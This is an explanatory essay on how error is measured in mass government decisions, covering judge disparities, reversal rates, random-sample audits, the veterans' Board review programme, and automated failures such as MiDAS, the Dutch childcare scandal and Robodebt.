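Reversal rates compare one level of decision-maker with another. Comparing decision-makers at the same level gives a different kind of evidence about error. In the early 2000s, a Colombian seeking asylum in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another, a kind of disparity lawyers call "refugee roulette". Half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that differed from the court's average by more than 50%.

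Disability decisions vary too, though not as much. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 2017 that a typical claim's chance of approval could differ by as much as 46 percentage points between administrative law judges. The state agencies' examiners also differ in strictness. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand used this variation mainly to study employment in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013). They estimated that for 23% of applicants, a stricter or more lenient examiner could change whether they received benefits.

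When a court assigns cases at random, differences between judges' approval rates imply a minimum error rate. Suppose one judge approves 30% of cases and another approves 70% of a comparable group. If both had decided the same cases, they would have disagreed about at least 40% of them. If each case has one right answer, one judge must be wrong in every disagreement, so their average error rate is at least 20%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it can't show which judge makes more mistakes. It also works less well for asylum, where the final step is discretionary and two opposite decisions can both be lawful.

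Similar approval rates across judges don't prove that their decisions are accurate. If half of claimants qualify, a judge who approves exactly those claimants has about the same approval rate as one who tosses a coin for every case. An agency could push all its judges towards the average rate and still have many of them approving the wrong people.

### Why appeals did not even out the differences

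One purpose of a higher appeal body is to make similar cases come out alike. A judge who refuses too many people should be reversed more often, and the reversals should bring that judge's results closer to those of colleagues. Hausman (2016), in *The Failure of Immigration Appeals*, tested whether this happened in the US immigration courts.

Hausman used an internal government database, obtained through a freedom of information request, covering more than 2 million cases from the early 1990s to 2014. The study was limited to immigrants who were never detained during their case. Some courts assigned these cases to judges at random, so large differences in deportation rates between judges in the same court were unlikely to come from differences between the immigrants. The law firm Fragomen's *New Study Reveals Surprising Data on Certain Immigration Appeals* (2015) reports that the chance of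 a deportation order varied by up to 40 percentage points within some courts.

The harshest judges ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues, but the Board and the federal courts were no more likely to reverse them. Hausman traced this to the speed of their decisions, because harsh judges also tended to be impatient. In some courts their cases ended months or years sooner. Immigrants often need that time to save several thousand dollars for a lawyer or find one who charges less. People without lawyers rarely appealed, so the Board seldom saw the harsh judges' most doubtful orders. In Stanford University's *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows* (2015), Hausman calls the assignment of a harsh judge "a one-two punch", because it makes a deportation order more likely and an appeal less likely.

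An invented example shows how appeals can even widen the gap. Two judges each receive 1,000 similar cases:

| | Patient judge | Hasty judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deportation orders | 400 | 800 |
| Appeals | 200 | 100 |
| Reversals | 30 | 15 |
| Reversal rate | 15% | 15% |
| Orders that stand | 370 | 785 |

A supervisor who looked only at reversal rates would consider the two judges equally good. But the gap between them grew from 400 deportation orders before the appeals to 415 afterwards, because the Board corrected more of the patient judge's decisions.

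The rules on adjournments made the problem worse. Under the test that Hausman criticises, an immigrant appealing a judge's refusal to allow more time had to prove that the refusal changed the outcome of the case. The people best able to prove this had found a lawyer and evidence anyway, so the refusal had harmed them least. Immigrants who never found a lawyer usually didn't appeal. Hausman proposes asking instead whether the immigrant acted reasonably, how much inconvenience a delay would have caused, and how many adjournments the judge had already allowed. Hausman also proposes simpler application forms, government-funded lawyers and Board review of a random sample of cases.

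The study is strong evidence that an average reversal rate can coexist with very unequal decisions. Its explanation probably applies wherever the first decision-maker influences who is able to appeal, as an agency does when it sends vague refusal letters or sets short deadlines. The study doesn't prove that the harsh judges were wrong more often, since some lenient ones may have granted relief to people who did not qualify. It also excludes detained immigrants, whose cases move faster.

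### Finding faults with reversals

A reversal rate is still useful for deciding where to look. If the rate for one office suddenly doubles, somebody should find out why, starting with whether the appeal rate changed at the same time. A higher reversal rate with the same number and mix of appellants suggests worse decisions or a new approach among reviewers. If appeals fell sharply in the same month, people with weak cases may have stopped filing. The success rate of appeals over Employment and Support Allowance, a British benefit for people too ill to work, fell by 11 percentage points in the year to late 2025, which is large enough to investigate in this way.

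An office with few appeals can have a high reversal rate by chance. Suppose reviewers reverse 30% of appeals across a system with 100 offices, and each office has 20 appeals a year. Even if the offices were equally good, about five would have a reversal rate of 50% or more. With 400 appeals each, random variation would typically be only about two percentage points, so a rate of 50% would be a clear sign that an office differed from the rest. A low rate is much weaker evidence of good work than a high rate is of trouble, because people who receive wrong decisions may not appeal.

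The reasons for reversals are more useful than the rate, provided reviewers record them in enough detail. The Board's codes distinguish a sustained appeal from a remand or a terminated case, but they describe what happened to the case and not why. A tribunal that wants the original agency to learn from its decisions could record whether the main cause was:

- evidence that did not exist at the time of the first decision
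- evidence that existed but that the agency had not asked for
- a change in the person's circumstances
- a different judgment on the same facts
- a mistake about the law
- incorrect data or a faulty calculation

Each cause calls for a different response. An agency can do little about evidence that did not exist when it made the decision, but it can change its forms and interviews if it keeps failing to ask for records. Repeated mistakes about the same rule suggest a problem with the guidance, and repeated data errors suggest a problem with the computer system. If reviewers and officials keep judging the same facts differently, more training for officials may not help until someone decides which group is applying the test correctly.

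## Checking decisions by random sample

Reviewers see only the decisions that somebody appealed, however carefully they record why they reversed them. A quality-control sample avoids this limit because the agency draws decisions at random from everything it has issued and has someone re-examine each one. A refusal that the claimant did not appeal is therefore as likely to be selected as one that went to appeal.

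In the invented system, 120,000 of the 1.2 million refusals each year are wrong, and appeal reviewers never see 90,000 of those. A random sample of 3,460 refusals would include about 346 wrong ones, about 260 of them involving people who never appealed. Sampling would also distinguish the careless agency from the careful one, though their reversal rates are almost the same. Accurate reviewers would find errors in about 10% of the careless agency's refusals and 2% of the careful agency's.

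### How many decisions to check

The usual formula for the size of a random sample is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here n is the number of cases to check, p is the expected error rate and e is the margin of error. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that about 95 of every 100 samples would give an estimate within the margin of the true rate. With an expected error rate of 10% and a margin of one percentage point, n is 1.96² × 0.09 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,460. A margin of two points needs about 860 cases, because doubling the margin divides the sample size by four.

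The total number of decisions does not appear in the formula. A small correction applies when the sample is a sizeable part of the total, but in a large system it makes almost no difference:

| Decisions a year | Sample for a margin of one point |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,570 |
| 100,000 | 3,340 |
| 1.2 million | 3,450 |
| 50 million | 3,460 |

Appeals grow with the number of decisions, but an agency that automates its work and makes ten times as many decisions can measure its error rate with the same small team.

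The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears US veterans' appeals against benefits decisions, plans its own checks this way. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the Board checks about 164 draft decisions a month from its newer appeals procedure. For an expected error rate of 12.5% and a margin of error of five percentage points, the sample-size formula gives 168, which falls to 164 after correcting for a total of about 6,000 decisions a month. That margin is too wide to show whether accuracy changed from one month to the next. Combining a full year of samples narrows it to about 1.5 points.

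### Small groups and rare errors

A sample that is large enough for the whole system can be far too small for part of it. Suppose 1% of the people who were refused needed an interpreter. A sample of 3,460 would contain only about 35 of them. If reviewers found errors in three of those 35 cases, the true error rate for the group could be anywhere from about 2% to 23%. Even if the group's error rate rose from 10% to 30%, the rate for the whole system would rise only from 10% to 10.2%, well within the margin of error.

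Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the decisions into groups and drawing a chosen number from each. The agency could check 860 interpreter cases and 3,460 others. It then has to weight the results by each group's real share of decisions. If reviewers found errors in 30% of the interpreter cases and 10% of the rest, combining the two samples without weighting would give an error rate of 14%, when the correct figure is 10.2%. The method works only for groups the agency has thought of and recorded, so it can't help people who needed an interpreter if nobody recorded that need.

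Rare errors need a different calculation because a sample may contain none. Under the rule of three, reviewers who check n cases and find no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 ÷ n. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, and is lower still for higher error rates.

After reviewers check 3,460 cases and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 0.087%. In 1.2 million refusals, that would mean about 1,040 people wrongly refused. To show that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is wrong, reviewers would need to check 30,000 and find no errors. Random samples therefore measure common errors well but are poor at ruling out rare ones, even when those are serious.

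### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Some agencies use samples to correct decisions as well as to measure their quality. The Board of Veterans' Appeals did both for nearly 15 years. Because the Board picked the cases at random, *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) could treat the programme as an experiment and test whether the checks made any difference.

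The Board selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions, and a team of full-time staff attorneys read each one for legal errors. When they found an error, they sent the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before the veteran received it. The programme's official goals were to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims reversed or sent back.

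Ho and colleagues obtained internal records on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. They compared how often veterans appealed reviewed and unreviewed decisions to the court, and how often the court reversed or remanded those decisions. Random selection gave both groups much the same mix of judges, medical conditions and lawyers, so the review was the only likely cause of any difference.

The study found no appreciable difference on either outcome. The team reviewed at least 30,000 drafts, so a shortage of data can't explain this result. If the appeal rate had been around 10%, a change of even half a percentage point would probably have shown up.

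If the memos taught judges to write better decisions in general, the comparison would have missed the effect, because the unreviewed cases would have improved too. But a lasting improvement should have reduced the share of appealed decisions that the court sent back, and that share was still very high years later.

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal documents that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because its two goals conflicted. Every error the team recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, so stricter attorneys would have corrected more decisions but made the Board look worse. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the reported rate stayed between 91% and 95% for more than a decade. The attorneys therefore objected to between 5% and 9% of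 drafts. Ames and colleagues, the same four researchers, argue that the Board used the programme mainly to reassure Congress.

David Ames had been chief of the office that ran the reviews, which gave the researchers unusual knowledge of how it worked. He had also designed a pilot for a different kind of review while he was there, so he was not a neutral observer, but the statistical result does not depend on his opinion.

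### What 94% accuracy meant

In 2018 the Board decided 85,288 cases, 62% more than the 52,661 of the year before, and reported an accuracy rate of 94%. Two of the researchers disputed the accuracy rate in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. They pointed out that a judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week and a typical file runs to thousands of pages. That allows about an hour and a half per case in a 40-hour week.

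The Board's record in the higher court proves little by itself about its accuracy rate, although critics often contrast the two. Curda reports that between fiscal 2019 and 2022, the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed. But the Board says that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions. If they appeal 8% and the court sends back 80% of those, it sends back 6.4% of all the Board's decisions. That would match an accuracy rate of 94% almost exactly, if the decisions that veterans did not appeal were all correct.

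The cases that both the quality team and the court examined are much stronger evidence. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. In the same decisions, the court found inadequate reasons six times as often as the team did. The team regularly approved decisions in which the court then found a fault, but these cases are a selected group, so they don't show how many of the Board's decisions were defective overall.

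The Board argues that the court is too quick to send cases back. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons for remand concern the Board's explanation of its decision. Most remands are agreed between the two sides' lawyers, without a judge examining the case. The court reverses the Board outright in only one or two dozen cases a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. These are good reasons not to treat every remand as a benefit wrongly refused. But court officials told GAO that when the department's lawyers agree to a remand, they are generally admitting that the decision contained a mistake of fact or law, or needed more information.

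### The auditors' findings and the Board's response

GAO examined a later version of the programme and found that it still defined errors very narrowly. Out of respect for the judges' discretion, the attorneys could count only mistakes the Board regarded as "undebatable". They could send the judge a memo only if a majority of the team and its chief agreed.

Even by this standard, the team found errors in 144 of the 1,779 draft decisions it checked under the newer procedure in fiscal 2022, or 8.1%. GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions contained at least one error, although judges may have corrected some of these decisions before issuing them. The Board did not know how many were corrected, because it did not check what judges did with the memos. It also had not studied why the court sent so many cases back.

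The accuracy rate was based on poor records. One official calculated it, and nobody checked the result. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined, and its two versions of the data for later years differed in ways that officials could not explain. Auditors had already told the department in 2002 to correct weaknesses in the Board's sampling and accuracy calculation, according to an earlier GAO testimony also titled *VA Disability Benefits*.

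In December 2024 the Board fixed its process for calculating the accuracy rate by adopting a written procedure under which a second official certifies the result, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a page on which the auditors track their recommendations. It also renamed the accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate", which is a more modest claim. Judges now have to state whether they will correct each error. Between October 2023 and April 2024 they rejected only 0.35% of the team's feedback, according to GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals*. The memos may be convincing, or the team, which is limited to undebatable errors, may raise little that judges would want to dispute.

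The Board refused to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, arguing that a study could pressure independent judges. GAO replied that the aim was to find misunderstandings of the law and offer training, without forcing judges to agree. In 2025, GAO still listed its recommendation for the study as open, along with one for a plan to study the causes of errors and remands.

A similar dispute has begun at the stage below the Board, where the Department of Veterans Affairs makes its first decisions on claims. According to MeriTalk, the department completed a record 3 million claims in fiscal 2025, reports an accuracy rate of 94.02%, and credits automation for both speed and quality. Employees quoted in NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* describe rushed files and pressure to produce. The share of claims denied rose from 35% in fiscal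 2024 to 38% in fiscal 2025, according to internal data. The higher denial rate doesn't prove that decisions got worse. Outsiders would also need to know what the department counts as an error before they could treat the accuracy rate as proof that decisions got better.

### Food inspectors who checked each other

Daniel Ho, who led the veterans study, also ran a trial in which checking did change how officials worked. Ho and Elias (2019, *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*) randomly assigned half of the food inspectors in King County, Washington, to peer review. The county includes Seattle and has about 11,000 licensed food businesses. For four months, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a colleague. Each recorded health code violations independently, and then the two compared results.

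The inspectors disagreed about major violations in 60% of the visits, even while looking at the same kitchen at the same time. The county used the disagreements to write clearer standards for the most confusing violations and to train staff on them. Peer review led inspectors to detect 17–19% more violations, and their separate inspections became more consistent. In an essay about the trial, Ho reports that the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to record violations. Many staff had expected the visits to cause resentment, but most came to like them, and the county made peer review permanent for all its inspectors.

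Recording more violations does not necessarily mean recording them more accurately, and inspectors still differed considerably. Kitchen inspections also differ greatly from benefit decisions. Still, the trial avoided the main fault of the Board's programme. Disagreements between inspectors did not lower any figure that the county had to defend in public, so the pairs had no reason to overlook them. Both inspectors also examined the kitchen themselves, whereas the Board's attorneys read a finished draft and looked for undeniable mistakes.

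Peer review takes more time than reading a small sample, since one day a week is a fifth of an inspector's working time. It also doesn't always work as well. Ho and Ouellette (2020), in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, tested a form of it at the US patent office, using outside scientific expertise. Examiners searched the scientific literature more and initially granted fewer applications, but the effects were much weaker and the costs much higher than earlier research had suggested.

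### Why Social Security checks grants more than refusals

Federal law requires Social Security to review at least half of the state agencies' approvals of adult disability claims before payments begin and, where it can, to choose those most likely to be wrong. No comparable rule applies to refusals, although the agency also randomly samples both approvals and refusals. At the hearing level, its Appeals Council has since 2010 reviewed a random sample of favourable decisions that nobody appealed. In fiscal 2011 it reviewed 3,692 of these decisions and took action on about 22%, for example by sending the case back to the judge.

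A good argument for reviewing grants more closely is that people who are refused can appeal, but nobody appeals an approval, which helped the bribery in Huntington last for years. Another reason is that the agency can show Congress how much money a review saves, since a wrongly approved claimant may receive benefits for decades. The cost of a wrong refusal falls on the claimant and never appears in the agency's accounts.

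The argument assumes that people who are wrongly refused will appeal, but many do not. In fiscal 2025, for every 100 initial claims, the state agencies refused about 64 and received about 27 requests for reconsideration, so nearly six in ten of the people they refused did not appeal. Some of them had weak claims, but estimating how many requires a random sample of refusals, because the appeal figures can't show it.

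Checking mainly grants can also push examiners towards refusal. An examiner who is unsure about a claim knows that a reviewer is much more likely to read an approval than a refusal, so refusing is safer. Social Security faced this criticism in the early 1980s, when it singled out administrative law judges for review because they approved a large share of their cases. The judges' association sued, and in 1984 a federal court criticised the agency's focus on approval rates for creating tension and unfairness. The court issued no order because the agency had already changed its policy.

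Social Security's later tools focus more on the type of error. Curda explains that officials drew "heat maps" of errors across all the judges, which showed whether one judge kept making a particular mistake or many judges did. Since 2011 judges have also had an electronic tool that compares their results with their colleagues', gives the reasons for any remands and links to relevant training. One of its measures is the "agree rate", the share of a judge's decisions that the Appeals Council leaves alone. The Council mostly sees refusals that claimants have appealed, so this measure has the same weakness as a reversal rate.

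### Mashaw's case for management

In the 1970s, Jerry Mashaw thought that appeals were a poor way to control the quality of benefit decisions and wanted agencies to audit their own decisions continually. Claimants decide which cases reach a reviewer, and those least able to appeal may be the ones the agency treated worst. A successful appeal also corrects only one case, often for a reason that seems particular to that person, and the official who made the mistake may never hear about it. A manager with a random sample can see the whole range of decisions and find where errors are concentrated.

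The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* credits Mashaw's work with leading ACUS, the federal advisory body on procedure, to recommend statistical quality assurance in 1973. ACUS renewed the advice in 2021. The essay, by two of the veterans researchers and a former Social Security official, argues much as Mashaw did that if an agency makes mistakes on a large scale, individual appeals will leave many of them undetected.

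Checking a random sample doesn't give any individual a hearing. In the invented system, checking 3,460 refusals would leave 99.7% of refusals unchecked. Even if the agency corrected all 346 errors it found, it would help far fewer people than appeals do, where reviewers reverse 27,000 wrong refusals. Reviewers who work from files also can't question the claimant, so they may pass a refusal that a tribunal would reverse after a hearing.

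Mashaw's approach also relies on managers who want to know the answer. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had random selection, skilled reviewers and a long run of data, and still produced the misleading 94% figure. Outsiders could show it was misleading only because veterans had appealed some of the same decisions to an independent court. Ames and colleagues therefore favour combining outside pressure, oversight by the people affected and management within the agency. This is more convincing than either side of the original argument, because samples find errors among people who never appeal, and appeals give individuals a remedy and provide an independent check on whoever grades the sample.

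### Rules to settle before the checking starts

An agency that defines errors after seeing the results can get almost any accuracy rate it wants, because the rate depends heavily on the standard reviewers apply. In the early 1980s, Social Security had about 3,600 hearing decisions re-examined. The judges had approved 64% of the claims. The Appeals Council, applying the same standards as the judges, would have approved 48%. Another office, applying the state agencies' standards, would have approved 13%.

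Recording several kinds of error separately is better than combining them in one rate. A refusal may have the wrong outcome, rest on too little evidence, or reach the right outcome with a poor explanation. Combining these errors invites the dispute between the Board and its critics, in which one side counts only undebatable mistakes and the other counts every remand. The agency also has to say whether it is measuring drafts or the decisions people receive, and what it will do for someone whose case it finds was decided wrongly.

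Reviewers should decide each case without knowing the original outcome. Someone who reads a refusal and its reasons first is likely to ask whether the refusal is defensible, which is an easier test to pass than whether it is right. A second reviewer should then decide some of the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. The experience in King County suggests that the two will often disagree, and how often they do shows how far the agency can trust its own measurement.

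A larger sample does not correct for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong refusals but also mark 5% of correct ones as wrong. They would report an error rate of 13.5% for the careless agency, whose true rate is 10%, and 6.7% for the careful agency, whose true rate is 2%. The agency can correct the estimate if double-checking shows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake.

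The people who grade the sample should not answer to anyone whose budget or reputation depends on the result. They need enough experience for officials to respect their findings, so an agency may have to borrow them from another part of government or rotate them through the job. Full independence is harder to arrange than a good sampling plan, so publication is an important second safeguard. In 2021, ACUS recommended that agencies disclose how their quality checks work and consider releasing case data without personal details so that outsiders can test the results. An agency should publish the number of cases, the margin of error and the definition of error alongside any accuracy rate.

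Two bills before the U.S. Congress would require some of this from the Board of Veterans' Appeals. One would write a quality-assurance programme for the Board into law, and the other would make the Board explain delays and remands in more detail in its annual report. A House committee approved an amended version of the second bill in May 2026, according to WTFVote's *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025* (2025).

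## Errors repeated across thousands of automated decisions

When a hundred officials decide benefit claims, they make different mistakes. One overlooks a doctor's letter, and another reads a rule too strictly. A claimant who asks for a second look usually gets a different official, who may well avoid the first one's mistake. A fixed program gives the same answer whenever it receives the same file, so running a case again repeats any mistake. Such a mistake can come from a shared error, which is a single flaw in a rule, dataset or model that makes many decisions wrong in the same way until someone fixes it.

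Officials who follow the same bad guidance also make the same errors, but some of them will notice an absurd result and object. Correcting a shared error once protects everyone whose case comes later, and the agency's records should show whose earlier decisions were wrong. Even so, the correction took years in Michigan, the Netherlands and Australia.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched its MiDAS system in October 2013. The software compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported. In some cases it spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, so people seemed to have been earning in weeks when they were out of work. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people no longer on benefits had no reason to open. If no answer came within ten days, it issued a finding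 of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed money, and the state could seize wages and tax refunds to collect it.

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records suggest a data import problem also left the system without all the information it needed to identify fraud.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). When the state re-examined the cases that the software had decided alone, it found 93% of them wrong. It then turned to about 28,000 others, in which staff had generally played some part. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff involvement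 seems to have reduced errors, but the error rate was still far too high.

Appeals had already pointed to the problem. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, and calls this a 92% error rate. That figure is a reversal rate, but the error rate was almost the same because the same faults lay behind most of the findings, whether or not people appealed.

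Poor notices kept many people from appealing in time. The appeal system was also overloaded with other unemployment cases, and FOX 17 (2016) reports that its backlog peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The agency had little financial reason to investigate because it was collecting penalties. Claimants sued in April 2015, and that autumn the agency said employees would start double-checking the findings.

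The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages as well. A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the fully automated findings stopped.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and checks the paperwork later. For years, it reclaimed the whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill. A parent who received €15,000 and could not account for a €300 contribution could owe the entire amount.

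This rule was a legal interpretation that officials applied, and software made its effects more unequal. From 2013, a risk model scored applications to select which ones officials would check, using whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship as one factor. Foreign parents were therefore more likely to be checked, and a small gap in paperwork could cost any parent who was checked their entire benefit.

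The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, out of about 70,000 who came forward. This proportion is not an error rate, because it covers only parents who chose to come forward.

The low reversal rate in early appeals would have suggested to a manager that the decisions were sound. Some lower courts thought full repayment was too harsh, but the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the rule until October 2019, so most parents who challenged it lost. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of one group of parents in 2017, but the practice continued. A parliamentary committee condemned the whole affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

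The reasons safeguards fail in such cases include political pressure for strict welfare rules, complicated appeal procedures and a lack of legal aid, according to research by the legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester cited in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026).

Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and those who can prove larger losses can claim more. Because this minimum is a flat sum, parents did not have to prove every loss before receiving any money. It is generous for someone who repaid a few hundred euros but far too little for a family that lost its home. Officials were still working through the larger claims in 2025.

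### Robodebt

Australia used income averaging on a much larger scale. The automated process had four steps, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out in more detail:

1. Take a person's annual income from tax records.
2. Divide it evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare each result with the income the person had reported while on benefits.
4. Ask the person to explain any gap, and demand repayment if the explanation is missing or inadequate.

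Suppose a student earned $13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the $13,000 over the year gives $500 for each of the 26 fortnights. The system would count $500 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

Before Robodebt, officials also matched tax and benefit records, but they investigated the most suspicious cases themselves and could ask employers for information. Robodebt left recipients to disprove the figure, sometimes for work done years earlier.

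Federal Court judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful debts at no less than 1.763 billion Australian dollars, asserted against about 433,000 people, of which the government collected about $751 million. Carney puts the number of people at 526,000. Debts based only on averaging had no proper legal basis, so in law their error rate was 100%. Some people had still been overpaid, and the settlement has a separate category for those whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount the government had taken.

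The scheme survived partly because officials misled the people who could have stopped it. The department's lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled the policy department while the scheme was being prepared for cabinet, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The government had paused the system in January 2017 after public criticism. In April the Ombudsman concluded that it was operating lawfully, and the system then resumed and ran until late 2019.

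The government first promised to repay what it had collected, and a court approved a further $112 million in 2021. A royal commission later uncovered documents that led to a second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), an average of $3,800 before deductions. They can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or an individual assessment if they can prove larger losses. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* in October 2026, the fixed payments were expected to end in March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028. The scheme, which was the main part of a package meant to save $1.7 billion, has cost the government more than $2.4 billion.

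### Losing cases and keeping the rule

Few people appealed against Robodebt at first. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, the tribunal received 106 applications about the online system between July 2016 and February 2017. The first level of the tribunal heard these cases in private, normally without the department present, and did not publish its decisions.

In March 2017 Carney, then a member of the tribunal, asked the department to address whether averaging was lawful. It sent written submissions that avoided the question, and he ruled that averages could not prove a debt. The department decided it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but it kept averaging other people's incomes and did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases.

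Kyrou (2024) reports in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that, between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first level questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. The department appealed none of its defeats to the second level, which usually publishes its decisions. Carney, in a University of Sydney article (2023), gives a lower count of 220 rulings against Robodebt and accuses the government of having "gamed" the tribunal.

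An agency that loses fairly should accept the result rather than appeal, and the department's lawyers had generally concluded that the rulings contained no legal error. But if the rulings were right, the department should have stopped averaging. Instead, it argued that some tribunal members still accepted the method. Kyrou also quotes a May 2018 recommendation not to challenge one ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". This shows a wish to avoid publicity in that case, though not necessarily in all 431.

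Some officials may not have known. The manager of the appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read the key 2017 ruling and that her 400 staff couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023).

Conceding to the few people who challenge its decisions costs an agency very little. The average Robodebt was about $4,100, so cancelling 431 of them would cost less than $1.8 million, or 0.1% of the total. The same tactic works in court. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the department recalculated one woman's debt from her actual income instead of letting her test case proceed. Carney writes that a second test case survived only because the government refused to pay interest on the money it had to return. That case ended in November 2019 with a court order that the debt was unlawful.

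An agency can repeat an error across thousands of decisions without any software. In 1981 the US Social Security Administration sharply increased its reviews of people receiving disability benefits. Over about three years it found nearly half a million of them no longer eligible, often without evidence that their health had improved. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled in 1981 and 1982 that the agency needed such evidence. Social Security accepted the results for the people who had sued, but told its staff and judges not to follow the rulings in other cases, a policy known as nonacquiescence. A person in California who did not sue could therefore lose benefits that someone with the same condition had kept by suing.

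Social Security argued that a national programme needs one set of rules, and that a regional court should not write them for the whole country. This argument is reasonable in New York, where another appeals court might disagree. It is much weaker in California, where the agency could expect to lose whenever a claimant reached the appeals court, and so relied on most people not getting that far.

About 200,000 people regained their benefits on appeal, but the rule changed only after class actions, protests from state governments and pressure from Congress. The government suspended the reviews in April 1984, and later that year Congress required evidence of medical improvement. Publishing decisions helps other people use them, but it doesn't force an agency to follow them. The court rulings on the reviews were public from the start, yet the practice lasted about as long after the first ruling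 as Robodebt did after March 2017.

### Finding a fault among scattered appeals

Even an agency that wants to find its mistakes can miss a shared error. Suppose the careless agency from the earlier example introduces a faulty income calculation and wrongly refuses 20,000 more people over a year as a result. If 5% of them appeal, 1,000 appeals arrive among the usual 116,400. With 200 reviewers sharing the work, each would see five of these appeals a year among about 580 others. A reviewer could decide all five correctly and never suspect that the errors had a common cause.

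If reviewers record a code for the cause of each reversal, and the software adds which rule and program version produced the original decision, the agency can count such cases together. It can then plot the weekly count for each code on a control chart, a tool from factory quality control that separates ordinary variation from a real change. For independent events, a common choice is:

alarm line = usual weekly count + 3 × √(usual weekly count)

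If reviewers reverse 90% of the 1,000 refusals, the fault adds about 17 reversals a week. Whether anyone notices depends on how narrow the codes are. The usual counts in the last two rows are invented.

| Weekly count | Usual | Alarm line | With the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reversals | 602 | 676 | 619 |
| Incorrect data or faulty calculation | 40 | 59 | 57 |
| Faulty calculation of income by this rule | 4 | 10 | 21 |

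The total barely changes. The broad code would cross its alarm line in about two weeks out of five, and the narrow code would cross its own almost at once. Narrow codes produce more false alarms, perhaps 30 a year if the agency tracks 200 of them, but reading ten files for each alarm is little work.

If the agency counts only finished appeals, it will find a faulty rule months late. If an appeal takes 40 weeks, the software will have wrongly refused about 15,400 people before the first reversal appears. The agency should therefore also count appeals by rule on the day they arrive, when it can already tell which rule the software applied.

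A control chart detects change, so it can miss a fault that was there from the beginning. MiDAS and Robodebt produced bad decisions from their first months, and a chart started then would have included the resulting reversals in its baseline. A new system needs a comparison with the decisions it replaced, or a fixed limit that triggers an investigation. Robodebt lost roughly four out of five tribunal decisions on averaging, which would have exceeded any sensible limit. If hardly anyone appeals, there are few reversals to count, even with good codes, and the agency has to rely on random audits.

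The warning also has to reach senior officials. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for alerting them to legally significant tribunal decisions, because the head of the department had not been told about the rulings on averaging.

### Remedies for everyone affected

Once an agency or tribunal finds a shared error, deciding the 1,000 appeals one by one is slow and leaves out the 19,000 people who did not appeal.

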